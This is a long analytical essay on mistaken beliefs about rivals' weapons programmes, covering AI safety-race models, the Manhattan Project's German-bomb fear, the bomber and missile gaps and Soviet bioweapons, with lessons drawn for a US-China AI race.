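Most of these models assume that the rival is in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues state this openly and point out that most countries never started a nuclear weapons programme. The assumption leaves out the simplest mistake, which is to believe in a rival that doesn't exist. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would win anyway, so it would choose complete safety. If it wrongly thought it had one rival, and µ and e were both 1, then without information about capabilities it would choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% risk of disaster.

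American AI companies already compete with each other, but believing in another rival that doesn't exist can still do harm. With the same numbers, two companies that wrongly believed they were competing with a third would raise the risk from 50% to 67%.

The models also treat safety mainly as a competitive disadvantage. In practice, some safety work improves the product. Customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a company may do this work even in a fierce race. The models fit other precautions better, such as delaying a release for months to look for a danger that customers would never notice. Even safety work that improves the product may not reduce total risk, because people may give more power to an AI that seems reliable.

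Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a country that came second might still build a dangerous AI or have an accident while trying to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this and find that it makes both countries less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, luck plays no part, nobody knows who is ahead, and µ and e are both 1, each country cuts its safety level from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

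## What did Szilard's fear of a German bomb lead to?

The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he helped persuade the United States to look into building one first. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in the first half of 1942, before the Americans had begun to build the factories for theirs. The fear was reasonable when Szilard acted on it, but the project continued after the German danger had passed, and the United States used its bombs on Japan.

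### From a secret to a letter

Szilard was a Hungarian Jew who left Germany soon after Hitler took power. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London on 12 September 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more atoms, and the reaction could grow until it released enormous energy. He saw that this might make a bomb possible and, according to *Are you really in a race?*, kept the idea secret for six years.

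In the winter of 1938–39, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with help from the exiled Austrian physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that neutrons can split uranium, as the historian Mark Walker recounts. Szilard asked physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish their next results, because Germans would read them. A team in Paris published anyway. In April 1939 a German official brought together a first group of scientists to study uranium as a source of energy.

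Szilard was right to worry about publication. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), German scientists learned from an American paper of June 1940 that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that might be explosive. This offered a second way to build a bomb. The explosive kind of uranium, U-235, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, but chemists can separate plutonium from uranium. American journals published nothing more on fission during the war.

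In July 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to see Albert Einstein, who had more influence than they did. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The letter contained little evidence about Germany, only that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments.

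Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* overstates the letter by describing it as advocating a Manhattan Project. When the economist Alexander Sachs took it to President Roosevelt that autumn, he explained "the desirability of encouraging work in this field", according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account. Roosevelt acted because he thought the United States couldn't risk letting Hitler be the only one with such bombs, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). But he only set up a small committee, and its first grant was $6,000.

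### The British report

The decisive argument came from Britain, where two refugees from the Nazis, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a short memorandum at the University of Birmingham in March 1940. They calculated that fast neutrons in almost pure U-235 would cause a huge explosion. Most physicists still thought a bomb would need slow neutrons, which would probably have made it weak. Frisch and Peierls seriously underestimated how much uranium a bomb would take, but Popp and colleagues consider their physics essentially correct. The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

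As late as May 1941, an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton was still thinking about slow neutrons. The blogger fiefoe's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (2021) reproduces passages from Richard Rhodes's history that describe how opinion changed. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Birmingham, convinced Ernest Lawrence in California, who convinced Compton. The chemist James Conant, who helped to run America's war research, said that Lawrence's and Compton's attitudes counted heavily but that the MAUD report was more significant. Conant officially received the report on 3 October 1941, and Roosevelt approved a serious effort six days later.

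Szilard's letter was therefore less important than its fame suggests. If he had done nothing in 1939, the Americans would probably still have received the British report in 1941 and acted on it. But fear of Germany also motivated that report. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Frisch and Peierls were as worried about a Nazi bomb as Szilard and Einstein.

### What Germany decided in 1942

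When the war began, the German army's weapons office took charge of uranium research. For the next two years, a few dozen scientists tried to separate U-235 and built small models of reactors. Germany was winning quickly and didn't seem to need a new weapon.

Late in 1941, the German invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, and an order went out to stop any research that wouldn't produce results in time for the war. The weapons office concluded that uranium couldn't affect the outcome and handed the work to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council.

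The scientists now had to find new supporters, partly to avoid service at the front. On 26 February 1942 their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, gave a lecture to senior officials. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had declined an invitation. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* reproduces the lecture in full. Heisenberg said that pure U-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force" but was very hard to obtain, and that a reactor could produce a second explosive of the same kind. On 4 June he spoke to military commanders and to Albert Speer, the minister in charge of war production.

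Heisenberg argued that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same, though he didn't promise a bomb in time to win the war. Walker writes that Speer then strongly supported the work. The programme was still tiny. Popp and colleagues give an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime programme, while Germany spent 2 billion on the V-2 rocket, 200 times as much.

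According to Walker, the German army's weapons office made the main decision against a bomb months before June 1942. Speer then chose to fund research rather than a crash programme. Belfield wrongly writes that Hitler decided against a bomb that June. Hitler seems to have shown little interest. Speer wrote in his memoirs that nuclear fission came up only once in about 2,200 recorded points from their meetings.

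Belfield also says that the Nazis held back partly because Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. This claim has some basis in Speer's memoirs. *The fear of setting the planet on fire with a nuclear weapon* (Yiu, 2020) quotes a passage in which Speer recalls that Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction might continue out of control. Speer adds that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a "glowing star". But the army had already withdrawn by then, for reasons unrelated to the atmosphere, and Speer was writing more than 20 years later. The fear may have made a bomb less attractive, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. Belfield's other two reasons, the time a bomb would take and the shortage of materials and workers, are much better supported.

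### How close Germany came

Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker thinks they did what they could with the resources they had, and that the German and American projects were comparable until the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never had a bomb project. Nobody in Germany wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and the army's long report of February 1942 contains no study of how a bomb would work. Without such a study, officials had no basis for spending billions.

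Walker's comparison is fair for the results of the reactor experiments. In mid-1942 both sides built devices that produced more neutrons than the scientists put in. But the German device, in Leipzig, used about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons down. The American device used 32,000 kilograms of graphite to slow them. Six months later, the Americans had more than 350,000 kilograms of graphite and their first working reactor, while the Germans never got a reactor to work.

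Popp and colleagues also conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even if it had tried. They find that it might have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had started a large, well-organised project by about mid-1940, and even then the chance of success would have been very low.

After the war, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had not built a bomb because, on principle, they didn't want to. Hahn said he didn't believe this, and another scientist privately called it absurd. Heisenberg gave a more practical explanation, according to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. He said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men.

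### What the Allies knew, and when

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was giving up on building one. Compton warned in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists, being as clever as American ones, would be doing the same things. They had seen the same possibilities, but they judged the work harder and riskier than the Americans did. Compton also wanted more support for his own laboratory, and a German threat was a good argument for it.

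German scientific journals contained better evidence. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, so anyone who knew the field could see that the people a bomb project would need had time for other research. Peierls read the journals for Britain and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942, he and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the latest papers and were not very alarmed.

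Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that Britain knew in the summer of 1942 that Germany had retreated from building a bomb, but didn't tell the Americans. That date is probably too early. Restricted Data dates the British conclusion to the end of 1943 and says that Britain did pass it on. By then the British had a spy in German scientific publishing, Paul Rosbaud, and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, which suggested that he wasn't running a secret weapons project.

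In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He had some reason for caution, because the Germans were collecting heavy water, and The New York Review of Books notes that nobody could think of any use for it except a chain reaction. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, read a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception.

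Groves had set up the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies into Europe and find out. In late November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from interviews and from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to get one soon. Groves seems to have doubted this until his men had seized the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945.

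American officials had already changed how they talked about the German threat. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of them that there had been a serious race early on. He was now using the German threat to justify what the project had done.

### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, wrote that he had agreed to work on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, and that he never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving Manhatten Project*). In March 1944 he heard Groves say at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had no bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

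Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, a 1985 article, he explains why others stayed. Most often they told him that they were curious to find out whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought that the majority had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

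Secrecy made it harder for anyone to follow him. The security chief at Los Alamos produced a file that accused Rotblat of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat could easily disprove most of it, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. (Belfield quotes a claim that officials threatened to deport him, but Rotblat doesn't mention this.)

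The project had also become enormous. In December 1942 Roosevelt had approved full-scale plants and a programme that eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and by the end of that year the first reactors for making plutonium were running. Popp and colleagues write that the project had immense momentum and that stopping it was out of the question.

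If officials kept building the bomb because they had already spent so much, they were making a mistake, since stopping wouldn't have recovered the money. But they also had a better reason to continue. Finishing would take only a fraction of the total cost, a working bomb was months away, and the United States was still fighting Japan. A project can be worth finishing even if, in hindsight, nobody would have started it. Still, building a bomb to use against a country that couldn't retaliate with its own required a new decision, and few of the people who built it had a chance to debate that. As early as 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, had told Roosevelt that their view of the programme would change if they meant to use the bomb against Japan.

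Szilard tried to start the debate in July 1945 with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He and 69 co-signers in Chicago argued that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed with Germany's defeat. They asked the president to decide himself whether to use the bomb, and not to use it unless the United States had published its terms for Japan and Japan had refused to surrender. They also warned that the first country to use the bomb might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's page on the *Szilard Petition* (1945).

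After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's publicists revived the story of a race with Germany. They played it up heavily, partly because it made a good story, according to Restricted Data's *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015). Two days after the attack, a New York newspaper exaggerated how close Germany had come to building a bomb.

### Did the fear bring nuclear weapons forward?

Belfield concludes that the scientists' main achievement was to make nuclear weapons arrive earlier, perhaps by a decade. Walker agrees that they arrived earlier. Without the threat of a German bomb, he writes, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards, because the Soviet Union wouldn't have made a comparable effort either.

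Belfield's main argument is that Congress would hardly have paid for the Manhattan Project in peacetime, because it took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. This is probably true, but a country with more time wouldn't have needed to spend so much. About two thirds of the money went on separating uranium for a single bomb. The plutonium works at Hanford cost about $390 million to the end of 1945, and the Los Alamos laboratory about $74 million. Spread over eight years, their combined cost comes to $58 million a year, or roughly 0.02% of American GDP in the late 1940s. This leaves out early research, but the United States could easily have found even twice as much once the Cold War had begun.

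A slower project would still have finished much later. Britain took almost six years to build its own bomb, from the decision in January 1947 to the test in October 1952, even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew that a bomb was possible. If the United States had started from a modest research programme in 1946 and taken six to eight years, it would have had a bomb between 1952 and 1954, seven to nine years later than it did. Belfield's decade-long delay is therefore plausible if nobody had ever feared a German bomb.

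But that would have required a large change to history, because it removes the fear from Britain as well as America. Smaller changes would have made less difference. If Szilard alone had stayed silent, the British report would probably have started the project at about the same time. If Washington had learned in mid-1942 that Germany had given up, Roosevelt might have kept the research and postponed the factories, which could have delayed the bomb by several years. Stopping in December 1944 would have delayed the bomb least, because the reactors and most of the knowledge already existed. It would probably still have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though nobody knows how many people would have died in a longer war with Japan.

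Whether the delay would have done any good is even less certain. Belfield suggests that international control would have been easier after Stalin died in March 1953. The early proposals failed partly because of Stalin's distrust, but also because the Americans lacked interest. The Soviets used a great deal of stolen American work to build their first bomb by 1949. Without a Manhattan Project they would have had no such work to steal, but they might still have built a bomb at about the same time as the Americans, in the middle of the Cold War and before anyone had seen what it did to a city.

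Some people at the time thought the bomb was coming whatever they did. Rhodes describes a fatalism "deeper even than fear", the belief that nature had made the bomb possible and any nation might learn to build it. They were probably right in the long run, but that doesn't mean the date was unimportant or that their work didn't affect it.

### Was it right to start?

Belfield himself says the scientists were arguably right to start work on a bomb, given what they knew. Germans had discovered fission, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Its army took over uranium research in the first month of the war, and in 1940 it captured the world's only large heavy-water plant, in Norway. Wellerstein thinks the US and Germany were in similar positions until 1942. A commenter on Belfield's essay adds that if a murderous dictatorship had got the bomb first, it might have ruled Europe, or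 the whole world, permanently.

The harm a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have done can justify starting the American project even if a German bomb was unlikely. Suppose that such a monopoly would have been 20 times as bad as building an American bomb for no reason, and that an American bomb would have prevented the harm. Starting was then the better choice if the chance of a German bomb was above about 5%. Someone who blames the project for the nuclear arms race might think a Nazi monopoly only twice as bad, in which case the chance would have to be above one third. In 1941 a sensible person could have believed it was that high. Einstein later called signing the letter the great mistake of his life, but he added that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification.

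This is a good defence of the decision to start, but it gets weaker with each later decision the Americans made.

| Date | What the Americans did | What Germany was doing |
|---|---|---|
| **October 1939** | Set up a small committee | The army had just taken over uranium research |
| **October 1941** | Approved a serious effort | A few dozen scientists were doing research |
| **December 1942** | Approved full-scale plants | The army had withdrawn and civilian research continued |
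| **December 1944** | Continued | There was no bomb project, as Alsos had reported |
| **August 1945** | Bombed Japan | Germany had surrendered |

The decisions of 1939 and 1941 were reasonable, and the first cost very little. Building the plants was also a reasonable precaution, given what the US government knew at the end of 1942, but it could have known more. Groves didn't appoint a special intelligence group until late 1943, about a year after the government had committed to spending billions. Reading German journals carefully would have cost almost nothing in comparison. It wouldn't have proved that Germany had no bomb project, but it would have given the Americans a reason to look harder before they built everything at once.

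By December 1944, fear of Germany no longer justified building the bomb, so anyone who wanted to continue needed another reason. Pablo, a reader of Belfield's essay, sees a separate lesson in this. A false belief in a race can start a dangerous project, and people who have invested heavily in the project may refuse to give it up when the belief turns out to be false. Belfield agrees and thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

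### How far the case carries over to AI

Americans who expect AGI within a few years could easily repeat Compton's mistake by assuming that Chinese leaders have seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion. Chinese leaders may instead have decided, as the Germans did, that the work is too hard or that their chips are more useful elsewhere. Heisenberg used the possibility of an American bomb to win support for his own research, and AI companies can use China in the same way.

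Germany's ignorance of the American bomb program suggests the opposite danger, that a government can miss a rival's real effort. Oak Ridge, the American uranium site, was using close to 1% of the country's electricity by the end of the war, and German intelligence apparently didn't notice. An all-out AI effort would be hard to hide from a rival government today, but only if that government was looking for it.

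The Manhattan Project was started for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but secrets stolen from it helped Stalin get one by 1949, four years after America. An American sprint to AGI could help China in the same way, and a finished model would be easier to copy than a bomb, which also requires uranium or plutonium.

But China is much closer to its rival than Germany was in 1944. Its companies are only months behind, so an American who fears them has far better evidence than Szilard had, though there is little sign that Beijing is sprinting. The US and China are also at peace, so their officials can talk to each other, whereas Roosevelt couldn't ask Hitler about his uranium research.

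Belfield hopes that scientists can use their power to prevent a mistaken sprint, since governments need their help. Scientists had that power in 1939, when almost nobody else understood the subject, but by 1944 the project could easily do without Rotblat. AI developers today are closer to the position of the project in 1944, because they have money, equipment and plenty of other people to hire.

Finally, an atomic bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. The Americans could build one unnecessarily and still choose not to use it, as Rotblat wanted. A superintelligence that its makers couldn't control would be dangerous as soon as they built it, and they might not get a chance to decide against using it. A mistaken sprint to superintelligence would therefore be more dangerous than the mistaken sprint to the bomb, which makes it more valuable to check on the rival beforehand.

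## How often have beliefs about a rival's weapons been wrong?

American intelligence made large mistakes about Soviet weapons during the early Cold War, both overestimating and underestimating them. In the 1950s it expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range bombers and then hundreds of long-range missiles, and both times the Soviet Union built far fewer. But the first Soviet atomic bomb came earlier than American intelligence expected, and in the 1960s it forecast too few missiles. Overestimates happened often enough to be worth guarding against, though a few famous cases can't show how common they are.

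### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched Bisons, new Soviet bombers that might be able to reach the United States, fly past in groups of ten, nine and nine. The US Air Force assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they showed. In 1956 the American intelligence agencies warned in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection.

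The Air Force based its forecast on the Moscow factory's floor space, the number of shifts it might run and how quickly workers usually improve. It also assumed, like everyone else, that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. A low production figure therefore looked wrong to the Air Force.

A group of CIA economists tested the forecast with the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. The Air Force thought the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. The economists saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never one ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently making batches of five, so the Soviets had about half as many Bisons as estimated. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

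The economists were right. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviets had only 30 of these bombers in 1956 and built 93 in all. In June 1961 American intelligence put the whole Soviet fleet of heavy bombers and tankers at about 150. Belfield says the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers in response to the supposed gap. That probably overstates the gap's influence, since the United States would have wanted many bombers anyway as its main way of attacking the Soviet Union at the time.

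### From bombers to missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts dropped the forecast of 500 bombers, and in November they estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Kaplan writes that there was no solid evidence for this number, and that the Air Force had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs". The United States planned to have 65 ICBMs in 1961.

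That same month the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower of a missile gap. Its members could not have known how weak the intelligence was. Their report was secret, but the *Washington Post* soon described it under the headline "SECRET REPORT SEES U.S. IN GRAVE PERIL", as the University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* recounts.

People feared that the Soviet Union would have more missiles and could use them to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy said the most critical years would be 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, but because it wouldn't strike first, those weapons would have to survive a Soviet attack.

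The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he declared that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. But the first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. It was enormous, needed a huge amount of ground equipment and used very cold fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long. American intelligence later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

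### Looking for missiles that weren't there

The first sign of a mistake was that the Soviets tested fewer ICBMs than expected. In November 1958 a panel of experts predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but by August 1959 the Soviets had conducted only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, though it still thought the Soviets could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

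Politicians were suspicious of lower estimates. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson then demanded that the head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, explain the change. It was a fair question, since nobody knew Soviet intentions for certain. But the old method was worse for forecasting, because most countries have other uses for their money and build fewer weapons than they could.

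By April 1960 American analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the Soviet test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that the forecast missile programme would involve up to 500,000 construction workers, and he could find no trace of them. The Air Force answered that spy planes had left most of the country unphotographed. Both sides had a point, because analysts could rule out missiles only by looking everywhere the Soviets might have put them.

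Flying spy planes over the Soviet Union was also politically risky. Soviet protests and hopes for arms control led Eisenhower to stop the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. He allowed them again, but they ended after the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960, on a mission whose targets included Plesetsk, a suspected missile site in the north. In August the first fully successful CORONA satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

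Human intelligence helped too. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev's large missile force hardly existed. That summer, photographs showed new missile complexes still under construction and ruled out many suspected sites.

The table shows how estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 fell over time. The figures for August 1960 come from the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), prepared for a senior CIA official.

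| Date of estimate | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 1960** | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the joint range |
| **August 1960** | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| **June 1961** | 50–100 | At least 120 | A few |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

Later analysis put the true number at four. It was 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The Air Force had once expected 640 by then.

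### Did the United States find four missiles?

Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force. He told The Real News Network that he learned in September 1961, through a breach of security, that the Soviets had only four intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Belfield dates this discovery to the National Intelligence Estimate of 7 June 1961. The American Prospect (1994) reports that an estimate from later in 1961 also put the number at four.

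The declassified documents don't support the June date. The June estimate, published in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives 50 to 100 launchers. According to the estimate, analysts couldn't confirm any launch site outside the test range, and relied on their sense of the programme's tempo and their judgment of how much they had probably missed. The estimate of 21 September, published in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), corrected the mistake, lowering the range to 10 to 25.

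The September estimate mentions four launchers only as a possibility. Analysts believed Plesetsk was an ICBM site but hadn't confirmed that it had launchers. They thought it might have as few as two, though "four or more is also possible". The low end of the overall estimate allowed for a few launchers at Plesetsk and the test range combined.

Ellsberg therefore seems to be right about when the estimate changed and how many launchers the Soviets had. He is wrong if he means that the official estimate gave four as its finding. Some passages are still secret, and he may have heard a colleague's best guess. His memory of the earlier figures is also inexact. He recalls the CIA's estimate as about 120 and the State Department's as about 160, but the June document gives 50 to 100 for most of the agencies and 75 to 125 for the State Department.

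Ellsberg also says satellites had finally covered all the possible sites, but the September estimate claimed good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely. With so much unseen, its range of 10 to 25 was reasonable, though it turned out to be too high.

### Telling the Soviets

Early in 1961, President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the missile gap Kennedy had warned about didn't exist. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, the Republican National Committee's newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". Nobody knows how far Kennedy had believed in it. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in an interview for WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that by February or March they had realised the United States was ahead. He was counting reliability, accuracy and explosive power as well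 as numbers of missiles.

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. *Time* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric said that one aim was to influence the Soviets over access to West Berlin. The speech also grew out of talks with America's NATO allies.

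The speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and Belfield thinks it may have made the Cold War more dangerous. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech could have looked like a deliberate humiliation in reply. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union tested the Tsar Bomba, which produced the largest nuclear explosion ever. Belfield describes the test as an immediate response, but Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke.

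Belfield's suggestion that the speech contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis is more plausible. The Soviets had few missiles that could reach America from home but hundreds of medium-range ones, and in 1962 Khrushchev sent some of these to Cuba. A government that discovers its rival is weaker than it thought may be less tempted to race, but it also has to decide what to tell the rival. The speech was meant to deter the Soviets, and Gilpatric didn't say in it whether the United States would now build fewer weapons.

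### Why the United States kept building

Fear of a gap had been one reason the United States built so many weapons. After Sputnik, it started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, it had about 170 ICBMs, 600 B-52 bombers and 700 smaller B-47s, according to *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new solid-fuel type.

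One reason to keep building missiles was that the September estimate still forecast growth in the Soviet force, to 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, which proved about right. It put the likely Soviet goal at several hundred in the next few years. Missile bases take years to build, so waiting for the Soviet missiles to appear would have been risky. Time magazine also argued in 1961 that a country that promises not to strike first needs missiles that can survive an attack, so comparing the two sides' totals is a poor guide to how many it needs.

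These are good reasons to build some missiles, but they don't show that the United States needed a thousand. Ellsberg says McNamara thought about 400 would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union but feared impeachment if he asked for fewer than 1,000. The Air Force wanted at least 1,600, and at one point 10,000. An economist advising Kennedy pointed out that missile spending could help the economy through a recession. Ellsberg was recalling these conversations decades later, but his account fits what happened. A smaller threat gave Congress, the Air Force and the manufacturers no reason to want fewer missiles.

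Officials also failed to ask whether the United States might now have more forces than it needed. Raymond Garthoff, who took part in an official review of the new estimates, wrote that the review considered only whether American forces were still adequate.

Belfield thinks the fear of a missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. This may be true of a large American force, but it can't be true of the missile itself, because the United States was building ICBMs before anyone thought there was a gap. By his own timeline, it tried and failed to test one in June 1957, before the first Soviet success and five months before the Gaither Report. Without the fear, it would probably have deployed its first ICBMs at about the same time and fewer of them afterwards.

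### What Ellsberg concluded

Ellsberg had joined RAND because he thought he was helping to prevent nuclear war. He worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer there. He later declined its generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to use it. He wanted to deter the Soviets from launching a surprise attack by making sure that enough American weapons would survive one.

Ellsberg wrote in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, which Belfield quotes, that "my clearances had been my undoing". Reading secret estimates made him and his colleagues feel they understood the danger better than Congress, the public or even the president. But the estimates were wrong, and few outsiders knew enough to correct them. He concluded that RAND had worked on an illusory threat, made the real dangers of the arms race worse and overlooked chances to reduce them: "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably,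 we made our country and the world less safe."

Secrecy also made the correction harder to believe. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues didn't know that the satellites existed, so a sudden drop in the estimate from a hundred or more missiles to a few would have seemed incredible. He couldn't explain it to them without putting everyone's access at risk. Belfield, drawing on Ellsberg, says that secrecy sustained the myth of the missile gap.

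This was true before September 1961 but much less so afterwards. Four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped to spread the fear of a gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets had "well under 50" ICBMs. Gilpatric's speech followed a month later. After that, the public could know that the United States was ahead, even if it didn't know by how much or how the government had found out. The build-up continued anyway, so secrecy can't be the main reason for it.

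The Soviets could have built many more of their clumsy first ICBMs but had decided not to. Ellsberg thought this "virtually demolished" the belief that they were pursuing world conquest like Hitler.

This evidence weakens that belief, because a government desperate to disarm America would probably not have passed up its best chance. But a more patient government might have waited for a better missile, and the Soviets were already testing new designs. The September estimate also included 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe, so Ellsberg's statement that the Soviets had "essentially nothing" applies only to missiles that could reach the United States. He makes a stronger case that the United States should have tried harder to negotiate a limit while the Soviet force was small, though nobody knows whether Khrushchev would have agreed.

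### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union was also wrong about its rival. President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and his administration destroyed the weapons. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviets then ran what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because they thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat.

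This is weaker evidence of a mistaken race than the missile gap, because the Soviets had other reasons to cheat. Belfield acknowledges in the comments on his post that the programme had become a large institution with an interest in growing and the power to lobby for it. People who worked on the weapons had every reason to assume Americans were doing the same. A government that has decided to cheat may also take comfort in believing that its rival is cheating.

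The case shows how hard it can be for a country to convince a rival of its restraint. The United States had given up its biological weapons, and Nixon had said so publicly. But the treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so a suspicious Soviet official had no easy way to confirm this.

### Threats that were real or larger than expected

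The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That July, the CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953, and Belfield mentions an American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade. It would have been a serious mistake to assume that fears of a Soviet bomb were exaggerated.

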